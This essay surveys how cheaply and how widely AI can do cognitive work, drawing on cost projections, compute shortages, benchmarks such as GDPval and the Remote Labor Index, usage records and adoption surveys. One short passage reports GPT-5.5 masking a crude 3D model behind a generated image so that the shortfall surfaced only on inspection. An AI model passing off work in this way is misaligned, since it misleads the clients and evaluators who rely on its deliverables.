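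The result with the spending cap is hard to reconcile with Ord's claim that expensive computing drives much of the trend. The finding about completed tasks is weaker evidence because it leaves out the money spent on failed tasks. Both analyses mainly cover software tasks with clear tests of success, so they are less informative about work such as contract review, where somebody has to judge the result.

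Even if Ord is right, the high price of a new ability may not last. In response to a related argument of his, Epoch AI argued that once a model reaches a given level of ability, the cost of that level falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, an agent that costs ten times as much as an engineer would match the engineer's price within about a year and a half. AI's economic effects would then come later than its abilities suggest, but the delay would not keep growing unless each new ability started out more expensive, relative to human labor, than the last.

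### A billion-dollar workload after ten years

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, calculates what the computing for a fixed workload would cost if it kept getting cheaper. The report assumes that each year hardware delivers 1.5 times as much computing per dollar and better algorithms let the same computing do three times as much. Together these divide the workload's cost by 4.5 each year, which the report rounds down to four. A workload that costs $1 billion today would then cost $1 billion / 4ᵗ after t years.

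The result depends heavily on the rate. The table below compares the fourfold case with a slower rate, a faster one, and a case in which algorithms stop improving after five years and only hardware keeps improving.

| After | Twofold a year | Fourfold a year | Tenfold a year | Fourfold for five years, then 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $15.6 million | $244,000 | $1,000 | $651,000 |
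| 8 years | $3.9 million | $15,300 | $10 | $289,000 |
| 10 years | $977,000 | $954 | $0.10 | $129,000 |

The threefold gain from algorithms comes from Gundlach and colleagues, so the calculation extends their result rather than confirming it. They studied open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because competition leaves sellers of these models little profit. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found that prices still fell about threefold a year. Excluding profits makes sense for a long projection because sellers can't keep lowering prices by giving up profit. But the estimate covers only 19 months, which is a short period from which to project a decade.

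Genewein and colleagues use the term "cognitive industrialization" for what would happen if almost anyone could afford the work that today's best systems do at great expense. That work would become a standard product available from many interchangeable suppliers, and firms could build large operations around it, as they did with mechanical power. Their examples include translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and producing hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch.

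This would follow even if the best models stopped improving, because the calculation covers only tasks AI can already do. Tasks that AI can do for $1 million would cost $1,000, and a great deal of work might move to machines without any new breakthrough. AGI would then arrive gradually in a strong sense, since nobody could point to a new model as the cause.

The argument is convincing for a roughly thousandfold fall in cost, which would take five years at a rate of fourfold a year. A millionfold fall is more doubtful, because hardware accounts for only about 58-fold of it and better algorithms would have to provide the rest. Epoch AI suspects that models below some size cannot be good general agents, however they are trained. If so, the gains from shrinking models will eventually run out, and the last column of the table may be closer to the truth.

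Genewein and colleagues raise other difficulties. Much useful work may need the newest and largest models, especially where people compete. When AI that finds security holes becomes cheap, for example, attackers use more of it and defenders have to do the same, so their total bills may not fall. Tasks that still require people could become bottlenecks, and AI companies may use much of the extra computing power for their own research.

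### Shortages of chips, memory and power

The price of an AI workload can fall more slowly than the amount of computing it needs, because buyers may compete for scarce chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, that growth would let the world's chips do roughly ten times as much of a given kind of AI work as the year before. Demand at current prices would have to grow more than tenfold a year to raise the price of that work, though slower growth could still keep buyers from getting all of the savings.

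Demand for AI has been growing very fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. In November, Epoch AI's *Publications* still described demand for chips as exceeding supply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

More efficient processors reduce only part of the cost of AI. Memory now accounts for nearly two-thirds of the component cost of an AI chip, so doubling memory prices would raise that cost by nearly two-thirds. Servers account for about 60% of the cost of owning a one-gigawatt data centre, and the rest includes the building and its electricity, so halving server prices would reduce the total by only about 30%. Firms also can't use their chips until they have enough power to run them.

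The supply of computing for AI agents seems to be catching up with demand. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run agents, accounting for memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. It also thinks that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on supply, and that the planned data centres could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

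It is unclear whether a shortage kept AI prices up in 2026. Zhu found that prices stopped falling from January to July, as they would in a shortage, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest fall, and Zhu does not attribute the pause to supply. By August, PYMNTS reported, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen their token prices within six weeks, so competition was still restraining prices despite the demand.

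A lasting shortage of computing would make the shift from people to machines more gradual. Each task that moves to AI adds to the demand for computing and makes it slightly more expensive for all the others, and in the long run wages may come to depend on the cost of computing. The effect would vary greatly between tasks. The company with 1,000 contracts pays $4 for computing and saves $35 on each review, so computing could become more than nine times as expensive before a lawyer was cheaper. But if an agent's computing costs $100 for an hour of work that an engineer would do for $120, a price rise of just over 20% would make the engineer cheaper.

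## Estimating the share of cognitive tasks AI could do

As AI gets cheaper, it takes over a task only if it can do the task acceptably. The feasible share is the fraction of tasks that AI can do acceptably. Calculating it requires deciding which tasks to count, how much weight to give each, and which year's list and weights to use. The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter doesn't specify any of these.

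Suppose an office does four tasks a week and AI can do the first two (the numbers are invented).

| Task | Hours | Pay per hour | Total pay | Can AI do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering orders | 40 | $20 | $800 | Yes |
| Answering customers' emails | 30 | $40 | $1,200 | Yes |
| Preparing accounts | 20 | $60 | $1,200 | No |
| Negotiating contracts | 10 | $150 | $1,500 | No |

AI can do two of the four tasks, or 50%. Those two tasks account for 70% of the hours but only 43% of the pay ($2,000 of $4,700). Whether AI can do "most" of this office's work therefore depends on whether the share is measured by tasks, hours or pay.

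Weighting tasks by hours is the natural way to estimate how much of people's time AI could free up, and weighting them by pay is better for estimating how much of the work's market value AI could produce. Counting tasks is easy, but the result depends on how finely the list divides the work. If the office listed orders from shops, wholesalers and private customers as three tasks, AI could do four tasks out of six, or 67%, even though AI's abilities and the office's work were the same as before. The shares by hours and by pay would not change.

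Leaving tasks off the list changes all three shares. Without the contract negotiations, the tasks AI could do account for 78% of the hours and 63% of the pay. Researchers who test AI often leave out work that involves dealing with other people, because it is hard to reproduce and grade.

### The changing stock of work

Now suppose AI takes over the first two tasks and the staff spend the 70 hours on something new that AI can't do, such as designing products for individual customers. AI can still do 70% of the hours on the old list, but none of the work the staff now do. A third measure is AI's share of spending. If AI does its two tasks for a tenth of what people used to earn for them, and the new work pays $40 an hour, AI accounts for $200 of the $5,700 the office now spends, or 3.5%.

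In *On the "economic definition" of AGI* (2024), the computer scientist Julian Togelius argues that economic definitions of AGI fail because once machines outperform people at most valuable work, that work loses its value and people find other things to do. Nobody a thousand years ago could have predicted that few people would farm and many would be management consultants or rheumatologists. He finds it "preposterous" to claim that a technology would beat people at work they invented in response to it. Whether a system meets the definition also depends on when and where one applies it, since a language model sent back to a farming village could give advice but couldn't milk the cows.

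But each machine in Togelius's history could do only a narrow range of things. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues point out in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) that electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living but could not do those people's next jobs. They argue that an AI that could do all of today's remote work would probably have general skills and could learn the new jobs too. If they are right, moving to new work would protect people only briefly.

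ParrotRobot (2025) addresses the choice of year in *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. ParrotRobot notes that more than half of people in England once worked in agriculture, yet it would be absurd to say that farm machines now outperform humans at most valuable work. ParrotRobot would therefore measure AI's share after the economy has adjusted. AI would have to do more than half of the work that was valuable by then and earn more than half of all income.

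Another user objected that someone in 1800 who asked what share of the 2025 economy was mechanised farming would hear a tiny number and wrongly conclude that mechanisation hadn't mattered. The same user worried that if AI did remote work almost for free while human manual labour stayed valuable, AI's share of income might be small even though it had taken over nearly all cognitive work.

ParrotRobot replied that people in such a world would not say they had AGI, because it couldn't do most of what they saw humans doing. Freezing the list at today's tasks has a different problem, because ordinary software might automate half of them over 50 years without anyone feeling that AGI had arrived. Word processors and spreadsheets took over much of the work of a 1950s office, and nobody called them AGI, so doing a high share of an old list of tasks is poor evidence of general intelligence. This is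 a strange objection to the gradual view, though, since that view expects AGI to arrive in roughly this way.

The case for freezing the list is that it separates what machines can do from how people respond. Statisticians who measure inflation price the same basket of goods in successive periods for a similar reason. If they dropped each item as soon as it became cheap, they would miss the fall in its price. They also update the basket periodically, and AI researchers could do the same by keeping a list from 2025, drawing up another in 2030, and reporting the share of tasks on each that AI could do. Evidence that AI did well on the old list but badly on the new tasks would support Togelius, while equal success on both would support Mazeika and colleagues.

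New tasks are already appearing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study of freelancing published with the marketplace Upwork in November 2026, found that demand was shifting and clients were asking for new combinations of skills.

### Rating tasks from their descriptions

The quickest way to estimate the share is to read a list of tasks and judge which ones AI could help with. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues did this in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), using O\*NET, the database from which Svanberg and colleagues took their vision tasks. Human raters and GPT-4 labeled a task "exposed" if they judged that a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. They separately marked tasks for which the model would need additional software, such as a program for searching a company's files.

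About 15% of US workers' tasks were exposed to a language model alone, and between 47% and 56% were exposed to a model with additional software. In the version published in *Science* in 2024, only 1.8% of jobs had more than half their tasks exposed to a model alone, compared with 46% once the researchers allowed for current and likely future software. The higher figures therefore depend heavily on guesses about software that didn't exist yet.

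Asking raters which tasks AI could do covers more of the economy than any other method, but the raters never saw AI attempt the tasks. MIT researchers have since reduced this problem by having workers rate AI's output.

A task can also count as exposed when AI only speeds it up. The lawyer in the earlier example still makes every decision, but her contract review would count because it takes twenty minutes instead of an hour when AI marks the doubtful clauses. The exposed share is therefore likely to exceed the share that the same AI could automate. It may still be too low for 2026, because the raters had the models of 2023 in mind.

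### Blind comparisons with professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on samples of professional work. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each sector, the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay. The researchers used model ratings only to decide which occupations were digital. GPT-4o classified each O\*NET task, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, were digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

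Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts in the same occupation compared AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. The blinding was imperfect, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and the experts judged its work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

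The 47.6% is how often the AI's work beat or tied the professionals' work, not the share of tasks AI could do. An AI exactly as good as the professionals at everything would win as often as it lost, so it would score 50% plus half the percentage of ties. A score of 47.6% could come from a model that is slightly worse than professionals at every task, or from one that is excellent at half of them and useless at the rest. Employers mainly want to know whether the work is good enough to use, and the comparison doesn't show that, because a report that loses may still be usable and one that wins may contain an error that drives away a client.

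Later results on these tasks mostly compare models with each other. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* uses Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with 1,890 points. Such ratings can show that models are improving, but converting them into a share of tasks requires knowing where the professionals would stand on the same scale.

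GDPval's main weakness is that each task comes with clear instructions and all the necessary files. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that require extensive unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people, and found that models did worse when the instructions gave less context. A test of this kind might include reviewing a contract with the company's policy attached, but would not include finding out from a manager why the company is willing to break that policy for one supplier. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in a review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, that even high scores on GDPval and similar benchmarks would not imply that AI could take over digital professions from end to end.

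### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI systems on larger pieces of work. Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects that professionals had completed, most of them freelancers on Upwork. The projects include architectural plans, animated advertisements, sound editing and data analysis. Half took more than 11.5 hours, and the average was about 29. The median price was $200 and the average was $633.

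An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and three people decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Many of the failures were basic. About 18% of the AI deliverables had corrupted files, and 36% were incomplete, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

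The scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reported that by 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. With 240 projects, random variation could move Fable 5.2's score by about six percentage points either way. Its lead is therefore probably real, but the gap between the other two is too small to rank them reliably.

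The Center for AI Safety estimates that the score doubles every three months. At that rate it would pass 100% within four months, so the pace has to slow. Some of the rise came from a better setup for the AI. In the July tests, agents had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI criticised each result until it accepted the result or the budget ran out.

In these data too, the share of work AI can do depends on how projects are weighted. At launch, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but they were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1%, but the projects Sonnet completed were worth about 50% more than those Grok completed.

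The projects are an unrepresentative sample of cognitive work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded teamwork, anything that required talking to the client, and back-end programming, which produces nothing evaluators could view in a web browser. This left 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. A score of 41.3% is therefore weak evidence of what fraction of all remote work AI could do, and it isn't obvious whether the true figure is higher or lower.

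Scoring is all or nothing, so an agent that did 90% of every project acceptably would score zero. Li and colleagues' work on partial automation suggests that a freelancer might still save a lot of time by using that agent and finishing the projects by hand.

### From a time horizon to a share

METR measures the time horizons that Ord used by giving the same software and research tasks to AI and to skilled people, whom it pays. It defines each task's length as an average of the times people took when they succeeded. The time horizon of frontier models, which is the length of task they complete half the time, has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Converting a horizon from hours into a share of cognitive tasks requires knowing how work is spread over tasks of different lengths.

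Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes this conversion for AI research to study whether automating that research could make AI progress accelerate on its own. The share can't be measured directly because there is no public list of AI research tasks. Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 categories weighted by staff time, but publishes only the totals.

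The conversion assumes that a model can do every task up to its horizon and none beyond it. The automated share α is then the fraction of working hours that go into tasks no longer than the horizon h. For tasks longer than four hours, Tadepalli assumes a Pareto distribution, in which long tasks become rarer at a steady proportional rate:

1 − α = B × (h / 4)^(−k)

Here B is the fraction of working hours in tasks longer than four hours, and k measures how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. B is 74% for the tasks that METR timed people on. Tadepalli's main estimate of k is 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60%, of the remaining work. The table shows the shares these values imply, along with the shares for the lowest value of k that Tadepalli considers.

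| Time horizon | Automated share if k = 1.31 | Automated share if k = 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 26% | 26% |
| 8 hours | 70% | 48% |
| 16 hours | 88% | 64% |
| 32 hours | 95% | 75% |

Tadepalli uses only the speed at which the remaining share shrinks, which is much more reliable than the levels in the table. The estimate of k is based on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. The longest timed task took 18.5 hours, so the last row is extrapolated.

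The tasks also come from a test suite, and there is no reason to expect their lengths to match those of the tasks in a researcher's working week. In an earlier METR study of experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects, only 32% of the hours went into tasks longer than four hours. Using those tasks, a four-hour horizon would give a share of 68% instead of 26%. But that sample is biased toward short tasks, the opposite of the test suite's bias, because METR had asked the programmers for tasks of two hours or less.

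Assuming a sharp cut-off at the horizon is generous to AI, because a model fails half of its attempts at tasks of that length. If a model had a horizon of 16 hours at a 50% success rate but four hours at 80%, an employer who needed 80% reliability would put the automated share at 26%, compared with 88% at the 50% rate. The choice of success rate matters less for Tadepalli's purpose, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at the same rate.

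Time horizons may not work for this estimate outside software. The Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rate on freelance projects stayed flat or rose slightly as the time people needed increased. A professional can quickly transcribe some pieces of music that AI can't, while AI can finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would take a person hours. If the time a task takes people doesn't predict how hard it is for AI, a time horizon can't be used to estimate the share of all cognitive tasks AI could do.

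### Why the estimates disagree

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both came out in October 2025, with best scores of 47.6% and 2.5%. GPT-5's time horizon was about two hours on the METR chart that Ord used, which would put its share of the hours in METR's timed tasks below 26%. These numbers don't contradict each other, because they measure different things.

| Method | Tasks on the list | Weights | What counts as success |
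|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues' ratings | Work across the US economy | Number of tasks | AI could halve the time |
| GDPval | Digital work in 44 occupations | Number of comparisons | At least as good as a professional's work |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | Number of projects | A client would accept it in place of the freelancer's work |
| Tadepalli's conversion | Software and research tests | Hours | AI succeeds half the time |

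Task length does not seem to explain the difference between AI's results on GDPval and on the Remote Labor Index. An average freelance project takes about four times as long as an average GDPval task. If a project consisted of four such tasks, and AI had an independent 47.6% chance of getting each one right, it would complete the whole project 0.476⁴, or about 5%, of the time, which is close to the actual 2.5%. But the same reasoning implies that AI should do much worse on 100-hour projects than on five-hour ones, and the Center for AI Safety found no such decline.

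The type of work probably matters more. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, which suit language models. Many projects in the Remote Labor Index require AI to check its work by looking or listening. For example, a 3D model of a house must be consistent from every angle. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often could not verify such work and correct their mistakes. The few projects that agents completed when the index launched were mostly in audio, images, writing and data retrieval.

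A trend in one of these measures also can't substitute for a trend in the others. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, but they started near zero, where a few common faults, such as corrupted files, can lower the score on many projects at once. GDPval scores started near parity with professionals, so they had less room for such a large proportional rise.

### What a cost-effective share would require

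None of these methods measures the share of tasks on which AI is cheaper than a person. That would require comparing the full cost of using AI for each task with the cost of having a person do it. Ratings of O\*NET tasks include almost none of this cost data, and Svanberg and colleagues had to estimate it separately for computer vision.

GDPval includes an expert's time and a typical wage for each task. Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated the savings if an expert tries OpenAI's models, reviews the output and does the work by hand when the output isn't good enough. They found that this could save time and money, but they had no cost figures for Claude, Gemini or Grok.

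The time spent checking AI's work could cancel the time it saves on short tasks. GDPval's graders took over an hour per comparison on average. Suppose that an expert takes an hour to check AI's work, that computing is free, and that the expert redoes the 52.4% of tasks on which Claude Opus 4.1 lost. A seven-hour task then takes an average of 4.7 hours of the expert's time (1 + 0.524 × 7), which saves a third. A two-hour task takes slightly more than two hours, so AI saves no time. A quarter of GDPval's tasks take two hours or less, though the shortest ones may also be quicker to check.

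The Remote Labor Index comes closest to including cost, with a measure called "autoflation". It is the percentage by which the total cost of the 240 projects falls if one uses the cheapest successful method for each:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(H, A) / Σ H

H is the freelancer's price for a project, and A is the cost of the cheapest AI that completes it, which is infinite if none does. Suppose three projects are priced at $100, $200 and $700. AI completes the first for $20 and the second for $250, and fails at the third. The automation rate is 67% because AI completes two of the three projects. It is cheaper than the freelancer only on the first, so the cost-effective share is 33% by number and 10% by value. Autoflation is 8%, because using AI for the first project reduces the total cost from $1,000 to $920.

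This measure leaves out the cost of failed attempts and checking, so it applies only if the client knows in advance which projects AI will complete. If the failed attempt at the third project cost $100, a client who tried AI first on every project would spend $1,070, more than the freelancers would have charged.

The latest scores have the same problem. If AI completes 41.3% of projects, trying it first on a $200 project saves an average of $83 in freelancers' fees. The attempt is worthwhile only if running it and checking the result cost less than that in total. In July, the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, and using that full budget on such a project would lose money on average. A client could do better by using AI only for the kinds of work at which it usually succeeds, such as sound editing.

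Checking projects can also require expertise. In one of the July tests, GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. The 3D model was crude, and GPT-5.5 had made the attractive picture with an image generator, but evaluators had to open the 3D file to notice. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, which gave GPT-5.5 a completion rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators.

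For time horizons, Redwood Research has capped AI's spending at a fraction of the human cost. One could put the capped horizons into Tadepalli's formula to estimate how much work AI can do within that budget, though this would leave out the cost of checking the work.

Set-up costs are harder to add, because the cost per use depends on how often a firm does each task. A freelance project may be a one-off, but the companies reviewing contracts do the same task hundreds of times a year. A benchmark would need data on how often each firm repeats a task.

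## How much cognitive work AI does now, and why use lags ability

The performed share is the fraction of task instances that people do with AI, whether AI handles the instance outright or helps a person with it. For contract review at the lawyer's company, it is 87.5%. Nobody can calculate the share directly for a whole economy, because nobody has counted every contract, email and invoice and found out how many involved AI. AI companies can see what people ask their own products to do, but not how much work people do without them. Surveys reach people who don't use AI, but few respondents could say what fraction of their contracts they gave to a chatbot. The best available estimate therefore combines usage records with surveys.

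### Observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, developed a measure called observed exposure from the usage records of Anthropic, which published the work. They began with O\*NET's task lists for about 800 occupations and with Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of which tasks a language model could do in half the time. They then checked which of these tasks appeared in Claude's records from August and November 2025. A feasible task counts as covered if the records contain enough work-related use of it, and otherwise it scores zero. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the score for a covered task as

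score = 0.5 + 0.5 × a

where a is the fraction of the use in which Claude does the work outright. An occupation's observed exposure is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by the time workers spend on each. Massenkoff and McCrory had Claude estimate those times, according to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026).

Suppose lawyers spend 40% of their time reviewing contracts and 20% drafting them, and that none of their other tasks appear in the records. Claude handles 250 of every 350 reviews outright, so a is 0.71 and contract review scores 0.86. Claude only assists with drafting, so drafting scores 0.5. The lawyers' observed exposure is then 0.4 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 44%.

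Massenkoff and McCrory give assistive use half weight because they want to predict which jobs AI might displace, and they expect automated use to matter more for this. They acknowledge that this weight and the cut-off for "enough" use are judgement calls, but found that other choices barely change the ranking of occupations. The scores themselves change more. The lawyers would score 60% if assistive use counted fully and 29% if it didn't count at all.

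In computer and mathematical occupations, Claude covered 33% of tasks, while 94% were rated feasible for a language model. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had no coverage. The gap between 33% and 94% exaggerates how far use lags ability, because a task that a language model can speed up counts fully towards the 94%, while assistive use counts only half towards the 33%. Even if all computer and mathematical workers used Claude as an assistant for every feasible task, measured coverage would be only about 50%.

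Once use of Claude for a task passes the cut-off, the task's score does not depend on how many people use Claude for it. A task that one lawyer in fifty gives to Claude could score the same as one that every lawyer gives it. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* reads too much into the score by interpreting it as the fraction of a feasible task that Claude was handling in late 2025. Observed exposure measures how many kinds of work AI has reached, and estimating how much of each kind it does requires other data.

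### The limits of one company's records

Claude is one of several AI assistants, and its users do a lot of programming. If accountants mostly use ChatGPT, accounting will look less exposed to AI in Claude's records than it is.

The records are also hard to sort into tasks. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, compared task data from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot with their own survey of US workers. No two of the four sources correlated above 0.4. Much of the disagreement seems to arise because an O\*NET task combines an activity with its purpose, while the software that classifies conversations usually has no record of the user's occupation. If a lawyer asks a chatbot to make a clause clearer, the software may record this as editing. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified under "Edit written materials or documents", although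 only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that task. Bick and colleagues conclude that estimates of occupational exposure based on such records, including Massenkoff and McCrory's, are likely to be inaccurate.

Their survey avoids this problem by starting from the occupation. In four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation and asked which they did and which they regularly used generative AI for. They describe use as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but no more than 70% of the people doing any given task used AI for it.

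These percentages probably still overstate the share of work AI does, because a lawyer who regularly uses AI for one contract in ten counts the same as one who uses it for nine in ten. Hours of use are a closer measure. Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology* compare two figures from August 2024, the 40% of US adults who used generative AI and the 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours in which people used it.

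### What firms report

For years, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services. The share of firms that said yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group. In November 2025, the Bureau started asking about AI "in any business function" instead. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of firms said yes between December 2025 and May 2026.

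Much of this apparent jump probably comes from the new question. A furniture maker that used AI only to answer customers' emails could have said no to the old question and yes to the new one. A chart that joins the two series would show a surge in late 2025 that may not have happened.

Firms have not been adopting AI faster than they expected. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% said they planned to use it within six months, and according to a Federal Reserve note (2026), adoption by the end of June matched this. More than 20% then expected to use AI in the first half of 2026, slightly above the share the Bureau had recorded by May.

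A count of firms gives small and large firms equal weight. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a more detailed Census survey from around the turn of the year and found that the 18% of firms using AI accounted for 32% of employment. Most of those firms used it in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT. In 23% of all firms, workers used AI for their own tasks, sometimes without the firm having adopted it. Two-thirds of users used AI only to augment work, and only 2% of firms had reduced employment because of it.

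### About 2% of cognitive work

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, needed a starting point for a model of AI's economic effects. They assume that in mid-2026 AI affected 14% of the economy's tasks, weighted by pay, and that people used it on 10% of the instances of those tasks. AI therefore performed

0.14 × 0.10 = 1.4%

of all work. The model assumes that AI affects only cognitive occupations, which make up 62.4% of the total, so AI performed 1.4 / 62.4, or about 2.2%, of cognitive work.

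| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 14% | Observed exposure: measured use of Claude, plus judgements about weights and cut-offs |
| Instances of those tasks done with AI | 10% | Judgement, informed by the Census surveys |
| Cognitive occupations' share of employment | 62.4% | Measured in a US labour survey, though where to draw the line is a judgement |

The 10% figure has the weakest support. Korinek and colleagues started from the shares of firms that use AI and lowered them, because these firms use AI for few tasks and on only some instances of each. The adjustment is sensible, but the surveys don't show how large it should be. If 30% of the workers who do an affected task use AI for it, and they use it on a third of the instances, the result is 10%. If the figure were 5% or 20% instead, AI would perform 1.1% or 4.5% of cognitive work.

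The 14% is probably too low for this purpose. The model counts an instance as done with AI even if AI only assists, but observed exposure gives assistive use only half weight. Giving it full weight would raise the figure to at most 28%. Korinek and colleagues also call the 14% conservative, partly because the data are from late 2025. If both inputs were twice as high, AI would perform 9% of cognitive work.

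The result also depends on how cognitive work is defined. The 62.4% includes nurses and shop assistants, who spend much of the day on their feet. If cognitive work meant only work that needs no physical action, and that were 40% of all work, the same 1.4% of all work would be 3.5% of cognitive work.

The estimate of work hours from August 2024 gives some support to a figure of this size, although the time people spend with a chatbot doesn't measure how much work the chatbot did. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a summary of research by Bick and colleagues, reports that the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 33% to 45%. The share of cognitive work that AI performs in 2026 is therefore more likely to be above 2.2% than below it, but these data give little reason to think it is anywhere near "most".

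### How much of the gap is delay

AI did perhaps 2% of cognitive work in a year when the best system could complete 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Some of this gap has causes other than slow adoption. Massenkoff and McCrory mention the limits of the models, legal constraints, and the need for special software and for people to check the results. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully feasible for a language model, but the task never appeared in Claude's records.

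Suppose AI can do 50% of cognitive work acceptably, is cheaper than people for 10%, and now does 2% (the first two numbers are invented). If every firm adopted AI tomorrow wherever it saved money, AI's share would rise fivefold, to 10%. AI would have to become cheaper to use before it took on the other 40 percentage points. If AI were instead already cheaper than people for 40% of cognitive work, faster adoption alone could raise its share twentyfold. Nobody has measured how much cognitive work across the economy AI can do more cheaply than people, so nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

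Bick and colleagues' survey suggests that delay explains much of the gap between what AI can do and how much people use it. Among people who do the same task, some use AI regularly and others never do, even though they have access to much the same models. Differences in cost can explain some of this, because a small firm does the task fewer times and so has a higher set-up cost per use. Ratings of what AI can do explained at most 44% of the variation in use between tasks. Clerical workers used AI less than the ratings predicted, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills, while people with a lot of autonomy used it more.

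### Why Kapoor and Narayanan expect decades

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 that the use of AI will lag behind its abilities for decades, and that building AGI would not end the delay. Their essay *AGI is not a milestone* appeared after some commentators had called OpenAI's o3 a form of AGI.

They first claim that AGI has no observable threshold. One could define it by a system's effects on the world, its inner workings or its performance on tests. A system's effects also depend on people's choices. For instance, an AI can't do the whole job of a medical researcher unless society lets it run large experiments on patients, and laboratory tests can't show whether society will. Inner workings are hard to observe, and developers can build systems that do well on tests but aren't very useful. A company's announcement that it has built AGI therefore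 gives other businesses no reason to change their plans.

Even a very capable system would need complementary innovations before it affected the economy much. Somebody has to turn the model into a product, workers have to learn to use it, and firms have to reorganise around it. Narayanan's slides divide the process into four stages, using programming as an example.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
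|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | Trials with users | Unreliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals building simple apps | Surveys | Learning and safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms |

The last two stages move only as fast as people and institutions do, however fast research goes. Safety is one reason. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on Kapoor and Narayanan's work, relays their example of a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Such failures give hospitals good reason to test new tools slowly.

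In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk given in July, Narayanan says he thinks AI agents sold as "drop-in replacements" for workers will disappoint in the same way that electricity first did in factories. Factories used to have one huge steam engine that drove all the machines through gears and belts. Owners tried replacing the engine with an electric generator and keeping everything else, which didn't work. It took 40 years to develop a better approach, sending power to wherever a machine needed it and laying out the factory around an assembly line. That also required changes in training, hiring and labour law. Adaptation to AI has hardly begun, he says, even in programming.

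The argument about thresholds supports gradual change less than it may appear to, because AI could have sudden effects even if nobody could say in advance which model would cause them. The case that change will take decades depends mainly on the later steps, especially the assumption that people will have to do most of the adapting.

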